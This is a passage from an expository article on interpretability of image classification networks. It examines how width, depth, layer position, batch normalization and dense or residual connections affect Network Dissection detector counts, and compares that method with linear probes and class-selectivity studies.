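In eight of the ten possible pairs of these five networks, the deeper network has more unique detectors. It is also the wider network in all eight. In the other two pairs, VGG-16 has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet, and ResNet-152 has more than DenseNet-161, despite having fewer layers and fewer units. Depth and width match the ranking in the same eight pairs, so the ranking cannot show which of them better explains the number of unique detectors.

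The doubt about which DenseNet layer was measured does not change this. If Zhou and colleagues measured the maps that feed DenseNet's last block, ResNet's res5c is both deeper (151 layers with weights against 112) and wider (2,048 channels against 1,056), so both explanations fit one more pair of networks.

Accuracy fits the ranking at least as well as depth or width does. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 are the most accurate of the five on ImageNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are nearly tied, and AlexNet is last. Zhou and colleagues also tested accuracy on new tasks by training a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer for several other image collections. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better.

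However, part of that correlation comes from including networks that learned without human labels, which had few object detectors and did much worse. Accuracy is also unlikely to cause the detectors, since rotating AlexNet's units removed most of them but barely changed its accuracy. More likely, some of the design changes that made networks more accurate also gave them more detectors, and depth is only one of those changes.

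### What width alone does to the count

A simple model shows how much a wider layer can gain by chance. Suppose a layer has $N$ units, a share $q$ of them are detectors, and each detector matches one of $C$ concepts at random, all equally likely. One detector misses a given concept with probability $1 - 1/C$, so all $qN$ detectors miss it with probability $(1 - 1/C)^{qN}$. The expected number of unique detectors is therefore

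$$U = C\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{qN}\right].$$

With 100 concepts and 40% of units acting as detectors, the results are as follows:

| Units | Detectors | Expected unique detectors | Ratio of unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 205 | 87 | 0.17 |
| 768 | 307 | 95 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 410 | 98 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 | 819 | 100 | 0.05 |

Every unit in all five rows has the same chance of being a detector, yet the widest layer has over 50% more unique detectors than the narrowest and a ratio only a fifth as high. Width alone therefore raises the count, as Zhou and colleagues concede, and lowers the ratio.

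The ratio also puts very wide layers at a disadvantage. Broden contains 1,197 concepts, so a layer with 2,048 units cannot have a ratio above 0.58, even if no two detectors share a concept. A low ratio in ResNet-152 therefore doesn't show that its individual units are hard to interpret. In the table of exact counts, a larger share of units are object detectors in ResNet than in AlexNet, but ResNet detects far fewer different objects relative to its number of units.

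The model's first row matches a result from a real network. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is a dissection report on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205 for about 1.2 million steps, and the numbers in its title are exactly the model's. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports slightly lower numbers after about 2.4 million steps. The exact match is partly luck, because real concepts are not equally likely. At 1.2 million steps, for example, six units detected grass, five detected trees and four detected roads.

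Some objects may be more likely than others to have a detector, which matters when the formula is applied to wider layers. AlexNet's 81 object detectors cover 40 objects, about what the formula gives for a pool of 50 equally likely objects. With that pool, a wider layer could cover at most 50 objects, yet ResNet-152 covers 84. Some objects may be rare and turn up only when a layer has many detectors, or ResNet may have a larger vocabulary for reasons unrelated to its width.

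#### Shrinking ResNet to AlexNet's width

The published counts allow a rough test of these explanations. If we keep each of ResNet's 2,048 units with probability 1/8, about 256 remain, as many as AlexNet has. The chance of removing all $k$ detectors for an object is $(7/8)^k$, so at least one remains with probability $1 - (7/8)^k$.

The number of objects that survive depends on how ResNet's detectors are spread over them. It would be highest if the 774 detectors were spread evenly over the 84 objects. Each object would then have 9.2 detectors and a 71% chance of surviving, so about 59 objects would remain. Only about 40 would remain if the second most common object had half as many detectors as the most common one, the third had a third as many, and so on.

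| Training data | ResNet cut to 256 units, even spread | ResNet cut to 256 units, steep spread | AlexNet, actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 59 | 40 | 40 |
| ImageNet | 59 | 40 | 21 |

For the networks trained on Places, width might explain all of the difference between ResNet and AlexNet if the spread is steep, and a good part of it if the spread is even. For those trained on ImageNet, the shrunken ResNet would still cover about twice as many objects as AlexNet, or more, so width alone probably does not explain ResNet's lead. The share of units that detect objects also differs more on ImageNet (42% for ResNet and 19% for AlexNet) than on Places (38% and 32%).

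The estimate is rough. An even steeper spread would lower ResNet's numbers, and the calculation covers only objects. It also does not identify what else gives ResNet its lead on ImageNet. Candidates include depth, skip connections and batch normalization.

### VGG-16 does better than its width predicts

VGG-16 has more unique detectors than AlexNet and a higher ratio of unique detectors to units, which width alone cannot explain. In the chance model, going from 256 to 512 units raises the count from 64 to 87 but lowers the ratio from 0.25 to 0.17. Because VGG-16 has twice as many units as AlexNet and a higher ratio, it must have more than twice as many unique detectors. If AlexNet had 64, VGG-16 would need at least 129, which is impossible with a pool of 100 concepts, even if every unit were a detector. VGG-16's detectors must therefore come from a larger set of concepts than AlexNet's, or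 be spread more evenly over that set.

The comparison between AlexNet and VGG-16 is the best evidence for depth among the five networks, because both are plain stacks without skip connections or batch normalization. VGG-16 has eight more convolutional layers, so depth is a plausible reason for the difference in distinct detectors. But VGG-16 also uses smaller filters, especially in its first layer, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

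GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 and has twice as many units in its last layer, but it has fewer unique detectors there. This may be because GoogLeNet's best detectors are in earlier layers. For five objects, Bau and colleagues list the two best-matching units in each of three networks trained on Places365. The table gives the IoU of the better unit in each pair.

| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
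|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

GoogLeNet's best unit scores higher than VGG-16's for four of the five objects and almost equals it for the fifth. Seven of GoogLeNet's ten listed units are in inception_4e, two modules before the last one, while all ten of ResNet's and nine of VGG-16's are in the last layer. Comparing only the last layers may therefore put GoogLeNet at a disadvantage.

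These scores are no fairer as a ranking of architectures, because they also favor wider networks: the best of many units tends to score higher than the best of a few. But they do show that the order of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet depends on the measure. VGG-16 has detectors for more concepts in its last layer, while GoogLeNet has the better single matches for most of these objects.

### What happened when AlexNet was made wider

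Zhou, Bau and their colleagues also tested width directly by modifying AlexNet and retraining it on Places365. Bau and colleagues call the first version of this experiment preliminary. They tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers after it with global average pooling, which reduces each unit's map to its average value. They then connected the 768 averages directly to the outputs for the 365 kinds of scene.

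The new network had many more detectors in conv5 than the standard AlexNet, and many more unique ones, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.5% lower. Removing the fully connected layers left it with six layers with weights instead of eight, though the number of layers up to conv5 was unchanged. So a network can gain many unique detectors without gaining depth or accuracy.

In their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues added a version that also tripled the width of conv2, conv3 and conv4. Its accuracy was about 0.5% higher than the standard network's, and it had more unique detectors throughout its convolutional layers. Width therefore benefits earlier layers as well as the one just before the output.

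The experiment does not fully isolate width, because the pooling changed at the same time. Neither paper reports a 256-unit AlexNet with global average pooling, which would show how much of the gain comes from the pooling. Global average pooling could conceivably have an effect, because each unit's average then contributes to the score for each kind of scene with no layers in between to recombine the units. But it does not guarantee a high number of distinct detectors, since GoogLeNet also uses it and ranks below VGG-16, which does not.

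Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. Duplication may also explain the plateau. In the chance model, going from 256 to 768 units adds 31 concepts, but going from 768 to 2,048 adds only five, because nearly every new detector duplicates an existing one. A similar plateau would therefore appear even if the additional units were just as interpretable as the first 256.

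The widest AlexNet has as many units in its last convolutional layer as ResNet-152, and both have versions trained on Places365. If AlexNet's number of distinct detectors plateaus far below ResNet's, width cannot be the whole explanation for ResNet's lead, but if the plateau is close to ResNet's number, little is left for depth to explain. Neither paper discusses this comparison.

Two other comparisons would better isolate the effect of depth. Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG networks range from 11 to 19 layers but all have 512 units in their last convolutional stage, so the width of that layer could not explain a difference in their detector counts. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 both end with 2,048 units and use the same kind of block. Bau and colleagues seem to have measured ResNet-50, since their code names a results file for the last layer of a version trained on ImageNet, but neither of the 2017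 papers lists ResNet-50 among the networks compared.

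## How do the detectors change from the first layer to the last?

Units in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, while later layers have more units that respond to objects and scenes. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in all four networks in which they compared several layers. Unlike the ranking of the five networks, comparing layers within one network keeps the training data and overall design fixed, though the layers can still differ in width.

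### AlexNet, layer by layer

The most detailed figures are for an AlexNet trained on Places205, and they are based on human descriptions rather than IoU. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed online workers the image regions that activated a unit most strongly and asked them to describe in their own words what the regions had in common.

Bau and colleagues used these descriptions in 2017 to check the labels from Network Dissection. Three workers had described each unit, and if their descriptions differed, the team used the one with the highest confidence. A unit counted as interpretable if new raters accepted its description as valid. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 images and either the human description or the Network Dissection label, without knowing which it was. They voted on whether the phrase fitted most of the highlighted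 patches. Zhou and colleagues later published the results by type of concept.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
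| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Because the layers have different numbers of units, shares are easier to compare than counts. Colour units fall from 38% of the layer at conv1 to 5% at conv5, and object units rise from 2% to 45%. The number of object units drops slightly from conv4 to conv5, but only because conv5 has a third fewer units. The share of units that are interpretable rises less, from 59% at conv1 to 76% at conv5, and dips to 49% at conv2.

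The units in the table are not detectors as defined by the 0.04 cut-off, and several can share a description, so the table does not give the number of unique detectors. Its smallest counts are also doubtful. Two conv1 units count as object units, although each covers only 11×11 pixels, too few to show most objects. In the second round, raters accepted the human description for only one of these two units, and for only one of the four scene units at conv2.

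### How good are the automatic labels in early layers?

Raters accepted the Network Dissection label for 21 of the 57 interpretable units at conv1 and for 138 of the 194 at conv5. They also accepted a larger share of human descriptions at conv5, but the gap in acceptance rates between human and automatic labels shrank from 45 percentage points to 20.

The main reason is probably that none of Broden's colour and texture labels specifies the direction of an edge, which is what many first-layer filters respond to. Bau and colleagues concede that Broden's simple concepts describe only a minority of conv1 units well.

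The rise in acceptance could also come from the mix of concepts, if objects are easier to label than colours and textures and conv5 simply has more object units. The breakdown by type allows a rough check. At conv5, raters accepted 67% of the labels for colour units, 39% for texture units and 75% for object units. If conv5 had the same mix as conv1, its overall acceptance rate would be

$$\frac{36 \times 0.67 + 19 \times 0.39 + 2 \times 0.75}{57} \approx 58\%.$$

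This is still far above the 37% at conv1, so the mix explains less than half of the rise. The estimate depends heavily on just 12 colour units.

A comparison of automatic labels therefore exaggerates the contrast between early and late layers. Judged by human descriptions, 59% of conv1 units and 76% of conv5 units are interpretable. The shares fall to 22% and 54% if a unit must also have an automatic label that raters accept. The conv1 figure is low in large part because the automatic labels lack words for patterns that people can recognize. A later study with human participants found that a layer's position only weakly predicts how easy its units are to understand.

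This problem affects the ranking of the five networks less because the ranking uses late layers, where the labels are best. However, acceptance rates have been published only for AlexNet, so it is unclear whether the labels are as good in the last layers of the other four.

### Layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152

Zhou and colleagues also ran Network Dissection on all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and on selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places365. In every network, the higher layers had more object and scene detectors. The paper shows the counts only in a chart, without exact numbers.

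Zhou and colleagues conclude that greater network depth encourages more complex concepts to emerge, but their evidence is about a layer's position within a network, not the network's total depth. Object detectors could be concentrated near the end of both an 8-layer and a 152-layer network without the deeper one having more of them.

The number of layers between the image and a given layer is a poor guide to what that layer detects. The fifth convolution of AlexNet is its last, and 45% of its units are object units according to the human descriptions. The fifth convolution of VGG-16, conv3_1, has eight more after it, and most of the network's object detectors appear only in the last few layers.

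That last finding comes from the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, who dissected all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They give exact numbers of distinct concepts for two of the layers:

| Distinct concepts | conv5_1 | conv5_3 (last) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 93 |

Both layers have 512 units and produce 14×14 maps, but the later one, two convolutions deeper, detects 82% more kinds of object. Width can't explain this difference, so the comparison is clearer evidence for an effect of layer position than the AlexNet table, in which width changes from layer to layer. It does not show that adding two layers to VGG-16 would produce more detectors, because the increase might happen two layers later instead.

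The number of parts peaks at conv5_1, before the last layer. A difference of three parts is small, but the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where the share of units that respond to object parts was highest around conv4.

### Why are object detectors in later layers?

Each convolutional layer combines the maps of the layer before it. A first-layer unit can only add up weighted pixels, which is enough to respond to an edge or a patch of colour. Suppose one first-layer unit responds to dark-to-light edges and another to light-to-dark edges. A second-layer filter that gives positive weight to the first unit on its left side and to the second on its right will respond most strongly to a bright vertical bar. Later layers can combine bars and curves into wheels and windows, and then combine those into cars.

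The ReLU between layers is essential for this. Without it, a layer would only multiply its input $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix of weights (leaving aside the constants that it adds), and two layers in a row would give

$$W_2(W_1\mathbf{x}) = (W_2W_1)\mathbf{x},$$

which a single layer with the matrix $W_2W_1$ could also compute. Stacking layers would then add no new kinds of pattern, apart from larger ones.

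Receptive fields also grow from layer to layer, and a unit cannot respond to the shape of a whole car if its receptive field covers only part of a tyre. The size can be calculated from the design. Let $r_n$ be the side of the receptive field after step $n$, $k_n$ the side of the filter or pooling window, $s_n$ the number of positions it moves at a time, and $j_n$ the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions on the map. Then

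$$r_n = r_{n-1} + (k_n - 1)\,j_{n-1}, \qquad j_n = s_n\,j_{n-1},$$

starting from $r_0 = j_0 = 1$ for a single pixel. AlexNet's first filters are 11×11 and move four pixels at a time, so $r_1 = 1 + 10 = 11$ and $j_1 = 4$. The pooling layer after them, pool1, uses 3×3 windows, which gives $r_2 = 11 + 2 \times 4 = 19$. Repeating the calculation up to pool5, the pooling layer after conv5, gives 195.

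A unit may use only part of its receptive field. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured how much each unit uses by covering 11×11-pixel patches at about 5,000 positions in an image and recording how much the unit's activation changed. They averaged the results over the images that activated the unit most strongly.

| Layer | Side of the receptive field, calculated | Side of the region that matters, measured (Places205) |
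|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 pixels | 17.8 pixels |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) gives the same 195-pixel receptive field for pool5 and an input size of 227×227. A pool5 unit can therefore depend on 74% of the image's area, but the measured region that matters covers only about 10%. That region covers 0.6% at pool1, so it grows enough to explain why whole objects fit into late receptive fields but not into early ones.

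Larger receptive fields are probably not the whole explanation. By the same formula, the receptive field is only modestly larger at VGG-16's conv5_3 (196 pixels wide) than at AlexNet's conv5 (163 pixels), yet conv5_3 has more than twice as many unique detectors. The additional steps of combination may account for this, since VGG-16 has 13 convolutions up to that point and AlexNet has five, but conv5_3 also has twice as many channels as conv5.

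A layer's closeness to the output also affects what its units detect, because training adjusts the weights to get the final answer right. In the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, the number of pool5 units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative object (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a collection of scene photographs (0.54). The late layers thus have units mainly for objects that help to tell scenes apart.

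In 2020, Bau and colleagues dissected a network with 15 convolutional layers that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a kitchen. Its fifth layer matched the most distinct objects and parts, whereas in classifiers the object detectors are concentrated near the output. The final layers of an image generator have to produce pixels rather than a class. Where object detectors concentrate therefore depends on what the network is trained to do, not on stacking layers alone.

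### What happens when the last layer loses units?

If late layers represent the objects that distinguish scenes, removing certain units should make particular scenes harder to recognise. In the 2020 removal experiments described earlier, VGG-16 could hardly recognise ski resorts without 20 of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units whose individual removal most harmed recognition of ski resorts in the training images, then removed them all together and tested the network on other images.

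Removing the 20 units most important to a scene cut balanced accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average across the 365 kinds of scene, barely above guessing. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points on average. Removing the least important units could improve accuracy for a single scene.

The 20 units are only enough to tell one scene from the rest. With just the ski resort units left, the network chose correctly among all 365 scenes 2.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the intact network. So the network relies on different groups of units to recognize different scenes, though the groups overlap.

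This helps to resolve an older disagreement about whether units selective for one class are important. Overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes, so it can change little even when accuracy on one of them falls sharply, as happened with ski resorts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) discusses a finding that removing class-selective units does no more harm to overall accuracy than removing other units, but this doesn't show that class-selective units are unimportant.

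Bau and colleagues also examined images that an attacker had altered, in ways people can't see, to make the network misclassify them. In one example, the network classified an altered image of a ski resort as a bedroom. The alteration weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and strengthened those of units for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose responses changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the false one.

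All of these experiments concern conv5_3, so they do not show whether recognising a scene depends on so few units in earlier layers. That seems unlikely, since many scenes share edges and colours.

### What do linear probes measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on all the activations of one layer while the network itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of a layer's activations for an image, the probe computes

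$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Each row of $W$ contains one class's weights for the activations, and $\mathbf{b}$ contains one constant per class. Multiplying the activations by $W$ and adding $\mathbf{b}$ gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The probe's error is low if weighted sums of the activations are enough to tell the classes apart, a property called linear separability.

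Alain and Bengio trained a probe after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a shorter relative of ResNet-152, to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To keep the probes small, they pooled each unit's map into a single number, so each probe had one input per unit.

| Blocks | Units | Probe error after the first of these blocks | Probe error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
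| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The probes' error fell after every block except the eighth, where it rose by one point. Later blocks have more units, which gives their probes more inputs, but this explains little of the improvement, because 53 points of the 63-point total fall occurred between blocks with the same number of units. A layer's position therefore affects linear separability even when width is fixed.

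Larger receptive fields cannot fully explain the improvement either. By the formula above, a ResNet-50 unit's receptive field is about as large as the whole 224×224 image after the eleventh block. The probe error there is 62%, and it halves over the remaining five blocks. However, pooling discards where in the image a unit responded, which may hurt the probes on early layers most because those layers have the finest maps.

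For Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, Alain and Bengio again found that probe error fell almost steadily with depth, though they show the errors only as colours. Each probe used 1,000 randomly chosen activations, which was a quarter of the activations at the smallest of the 17 probed positions and about 0.2% at the largest, so the comparison is not entirely fair. However, the 11 positions with more than 200,000 activations each are reasonably comparable.

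Probes can also show that a layer contributes nothing. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately poor 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, with one connection that bypassed the first half of the layers. The network could be trained, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. A network's number of layers can therefore overstate how much processing it does.

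A falling probe error does not mean that later layers contain more information about the class. Each layer computes its output only from what it receives, so if $Y$ is the class and $H_n$ the activations of layer $n$ in a plain stack,

$$I(Y; H_{n+1}) \le I(Y; H_n),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Later layers can only keep or lose information. What improves is its form: facts that were spread over many pixels in a complicated way become available to a simple weighted sum.

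### Why can a layer be easy to probe but have few detectors?

A probe can combine every unit in the layer, while Network Dissection tests one unit at a time. A probe's weights for one class define a direction, which is a particular mixture of units. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such directions as units too, because each gives one number per input and may match a concept. A layer can therefore have a clear direction for a concept even if no single unit in it matches the concept.

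In the rotation experiment, most of the unique detectors disappear, but a probe's error need not change, because the probe can undo the rotation in its own weights, just as a later layer can.

A unit can mix many concepts and still count as a detector. For a concept that covers 0.5% of Broden's pixels, the 0.04 cut-off requires the concept to fill just over a thirteenth of the unit's mask, as calculated earlier. A unit whose mask is divided equally among 12 such concepts therefore passes, but gets only one label. If the mask is divided equally among 13 or more, the unit doesn't count as a detector for any of them. A probe may still be able to recover each concept if the layer has enough units with different mixtures.

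Another difference is that Alain and Bengio's probes predict ImageNet classes, whereas Network Dissection tests for the concepts in Broden. A layer could have low probe error but few detectors if, for example, it separated terriers from spaniels by features that Broden doesn't label. Probes can be trained on other labels, so this difference is not inherent in the method.

A probe can reach a low error even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes on the layers of a small network for handwritten digits before training, when all its weights were random. The probe error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through the network, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. A classifier can do well on an easy task by combining enough random filters, even though those filters have no particular reason to match nameable concepts.

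## What do skip connections, dense connections and batch normalization do to the count?

ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 have the most unique detectors of the five networks, and they are the only two that use batch normalization. But when Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell significantly, even though accuracy rose slightly.

The AlexNet result comes from a controlled test that kept the layers and training images the same, while the ranking compares published networks that differ in many ways besides batch normalization. The controlled test is therefore better evidence about the effect of batch normalization, but it doesn't explain why two networks that use it throughout still rank highest.

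### Batch normalization and dropout in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places205 and trained two variants of it, one with batch normalization at every convolutional layer and one without dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any single one. AlexNet normally uses it only in its fully connected layers.

| Version of AlexNet | Top-1 accuracy | Detectors, compared with the standard version |
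|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.0% | – |
| With batch normalization | 50.5% | significantly fewer unique detectors |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |

The counts appear only as bars in a chart. Retraining the standard version from other random starting weights hardly changed its counts, so the drop with batch normalization is probably not due to chance, although the chart has only one run of that variant. Training AlexNet without dropout also reduced the number of some types of detector, which is puzzling because ResNet uses batch normalization and trains without dropout.

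Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalization evens out the scales of the units, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. Since a random rotation removed most of AlexNet's unique detectors, a gradual rotation during training could have a similar effect. They call this an intuition and did not test it.

Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 100 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, each new unit has a variance of 50.5 and the two are strongly correlated. If normalization first gives both original units a variance of 1, the rotated units remain uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so these statistics no longer distinguish the original axes from any others.

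However, batch normalization rescales each unit separately and leaves correlations between units in place, so the activations of real layers are not distributed the same way in every direction. The ReLU also acts on each unit separately. In the earlier example, the rotated dog and wheel units have the values $u_1 = 2.83$ and $u_2 = -1.41$ when $d = 3$ and $w = 1$. If a ReLU follows, $u_2$ becomes 0, and later layers cannot recover $d$ and $w$ from $u_1$ alone. The choice of axes therefore still affects what information the network keeps, with or without normalization.

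The rescaling in the finished network cannot explain the drop either. After training, batch normalization only multiplies a unit's activations by one constant and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, the unit's top 0.5% of activations stay at the same positions, and Network Dissection gives the unit the same label. So the variant must have lost detectors because training with normalization led to different filters.

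*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* offers a partial check on the rotation idea. It compares the effect of removing single units with that of removing random directions, meaning random mixtures of units, and measures each by the largest fall in accuracy for any single class. The networks tested were AlexNet and ResNet18, a small relative of ResNet-152 that also uses batch normalization. In both, removing a unit lowered accuracy on particular classes more than removing a random direction did. So the axes of a normalized network are not arbitrary, though normalization may still weaken their alignment with concepts.

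The same researchers also added batch normalization to an AlexNet trained on Places365. Accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit did less harm to the worst-affected class, so the units had become less specialised. This fits the lower count on Places205 but does not replicate it, because they did not publish Network Dissection results for this version.

A version of the network with dropout in conv5, where training switched off a random half of the units in each batch, had far fewer interpretable units and was 2% less accurate. Dropout in the fully connected layers, by contrast, went together with more object detectors. A likely reason is that a network cannot depend on a single bed-detecting unit that is switched off half the time, so it has to spread information about beds over many units. Dropout after conv5 does not switch that unit off. Some specialisation remained in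 the network with conv5 dropout, where the units of conv4 became more important to single classes.

### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran another controlled test of batch normalization. They trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, four times with batch normalization and four times without. For each unit they took the average activation for every class and computed its class selectivity:

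$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

Units in the normalized networks had much lower class selectivity. But their mutual information with the class was higher, so a unit's activation gave more information about which class an image belonged to. The normalized networks also kept their accuracy for longer as the researchers removed units.

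Lower selectivity and higher information can go together. For example, a unit that is on for everything with fur, which in CIFAR-10 means cats, dogs, deer and horses, would be less selective but carry more information than a unit that is on for every cat and nothing else.

| Unit | $\mu_{max}$ | $\mu_{-max}$ | Class selectivity | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.47 bits |
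| Fur | 1 | 3/9 | 0.5 | 0.97 bits |

The fur unit is half as selective but gives twice as much information about the class, because it splits the ten classes more evenly, and it is just as easy to name. The CIFAR-10 result could therefore mean that batch normalization replaces units for single classes with units for shared features, which Network Dissection might still count as concept detectors. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features. Their experiment supports the view that normalization changes what single units do, but it does not confirm that it reduces the number of concept detectors.

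Normalization does not stop units from specialising in later layers either. Class selectivity rose with depth in the CIFAR-10 network and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, much as object detectors become more common towards the end of a network.

Morcos and colleagues also found, as discussed earlier, that removing class-selective units harms overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Removing a unit shows only whether a trained network depends on it. The network might have done equally well if it had never learned selective units.

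Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by controlling selectivity during training. A network normally adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. They added a second term:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. Training reduces selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative, because selectivity then increases the loss, and raises selectivity when $\alpha$ is positive.

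Reducing selectivity improved the accuracy of a ResNet18 on a reduced version of ImageNet by over 2%. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by about 2%. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy in every network tested, even when the increase was small.

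This makes the AlexNet result less surprising. If a network can classify images as well or better with less class information in individual units, batch normalization can raise accuracy while lowering the number of detectors.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved from single units to mixtures of units, as it would after a rotation. They searched for the most selective mixtures they could find and concluded that training had suppressed selectivity there too. Single units can therefore lose their specialisation without a rotation, so the drop in AlexNet's detectors is not by itself evidence for the rotation explanation. That explanation could still be right, because Leavitt and Morcos changed the loss rather than the normalization.

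### What is a unit in each design?

Network Dissection treats all channels in a layer the same way, but channels in the last stage of DenseNet differ in kind from those in the last stage of VGG.

| Network | What one unit in the last stage contains | Units that the final step computes from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | the output of one filter | 512 of 512 |
| GoogLeNet | the output of one filter in one of four branches | 1,024 of 1,024 |
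| ResNet-152 | a running sum over several blocks | none, but it adds to all 2,048 |
| DenseNet-161 | the output of one of many layers, kept unchanged | 48 of 2,208 |

In AlexNet and GoogLeNet, as in VGG, each unit is a single filter's output. GoogLeNet's 3×3 and 5×5 branches are one layer deeper than its 1×1 branch because they reduce the input first.

In ResNet, each block adds its result to what it receives. If $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the signal at the start of a stage and $F_i$ is what block $i$ computes, then after $n$ blocks

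$$\mathbf{h}_n = \mathbf{h}_0 + F_1(\mathbf{h}_0) + F_2(\mathbf{h}_1) + \dots + F_n(\mathbf{h}_{n-1}).$$

ResNet-152 also applies a ReLU after every addition, so the formula is exact only where the running sums stay positive. The network's last stage has three blocks. If a unit starts that stage at 2 and the blocks add 1, −0.5 and 3, its final activation is 5.5. Network Dissection uses only the total, so a "dog" label doesn't show whether all the contributions came from dogs or only the largest one.

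DenseNet is the hardest case. The 24 layers of its last block each add 48 maps, which brings the total from 1,056 to 2,208. So 48% of the maps in the final output come from before the block, and only 2% come from its last layer. The maps also differ in depth. Those that enter the block have 112 layers with weights behind them, including the one that produces them, and those from the block's last layer have 160. The average over all 2,208 maps is 125.

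A dense block keeps every feature map unchanged in its output, and Network Dissection labels each map separately, so a detector that exists at the start of the block still exists at the end. The number of unique detectors can therefore only rise or stay the same within the block. A plain stack can lose detectors, as in VGG-16, where conv5_3 has detectors for slightly fewer parts than conv5_1.

The full output of DenseNet's last block is thus closer to a collection of 25 layers than to one layer. A fairer comparison could pool the 1,536 units in VGG-16's conv5_1 to conv5_3 and count the different concepts they detect. Using only DenseNet's 48 newest maps would put DenseNet at a disadvantage, since 48 units can have at most 48 unique detectors.

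It is unclear how far this affects the published ranking, because Zhou and colleagues may have measured the 1,056 maps that enter the last block instead. A single transition layer computes all of those maps, so they are comparable to the output of an ordinary layer. But in that case DenseNet's count leaves out everything its last 24 layers add.

### Do residual blocks refine features or replace them?

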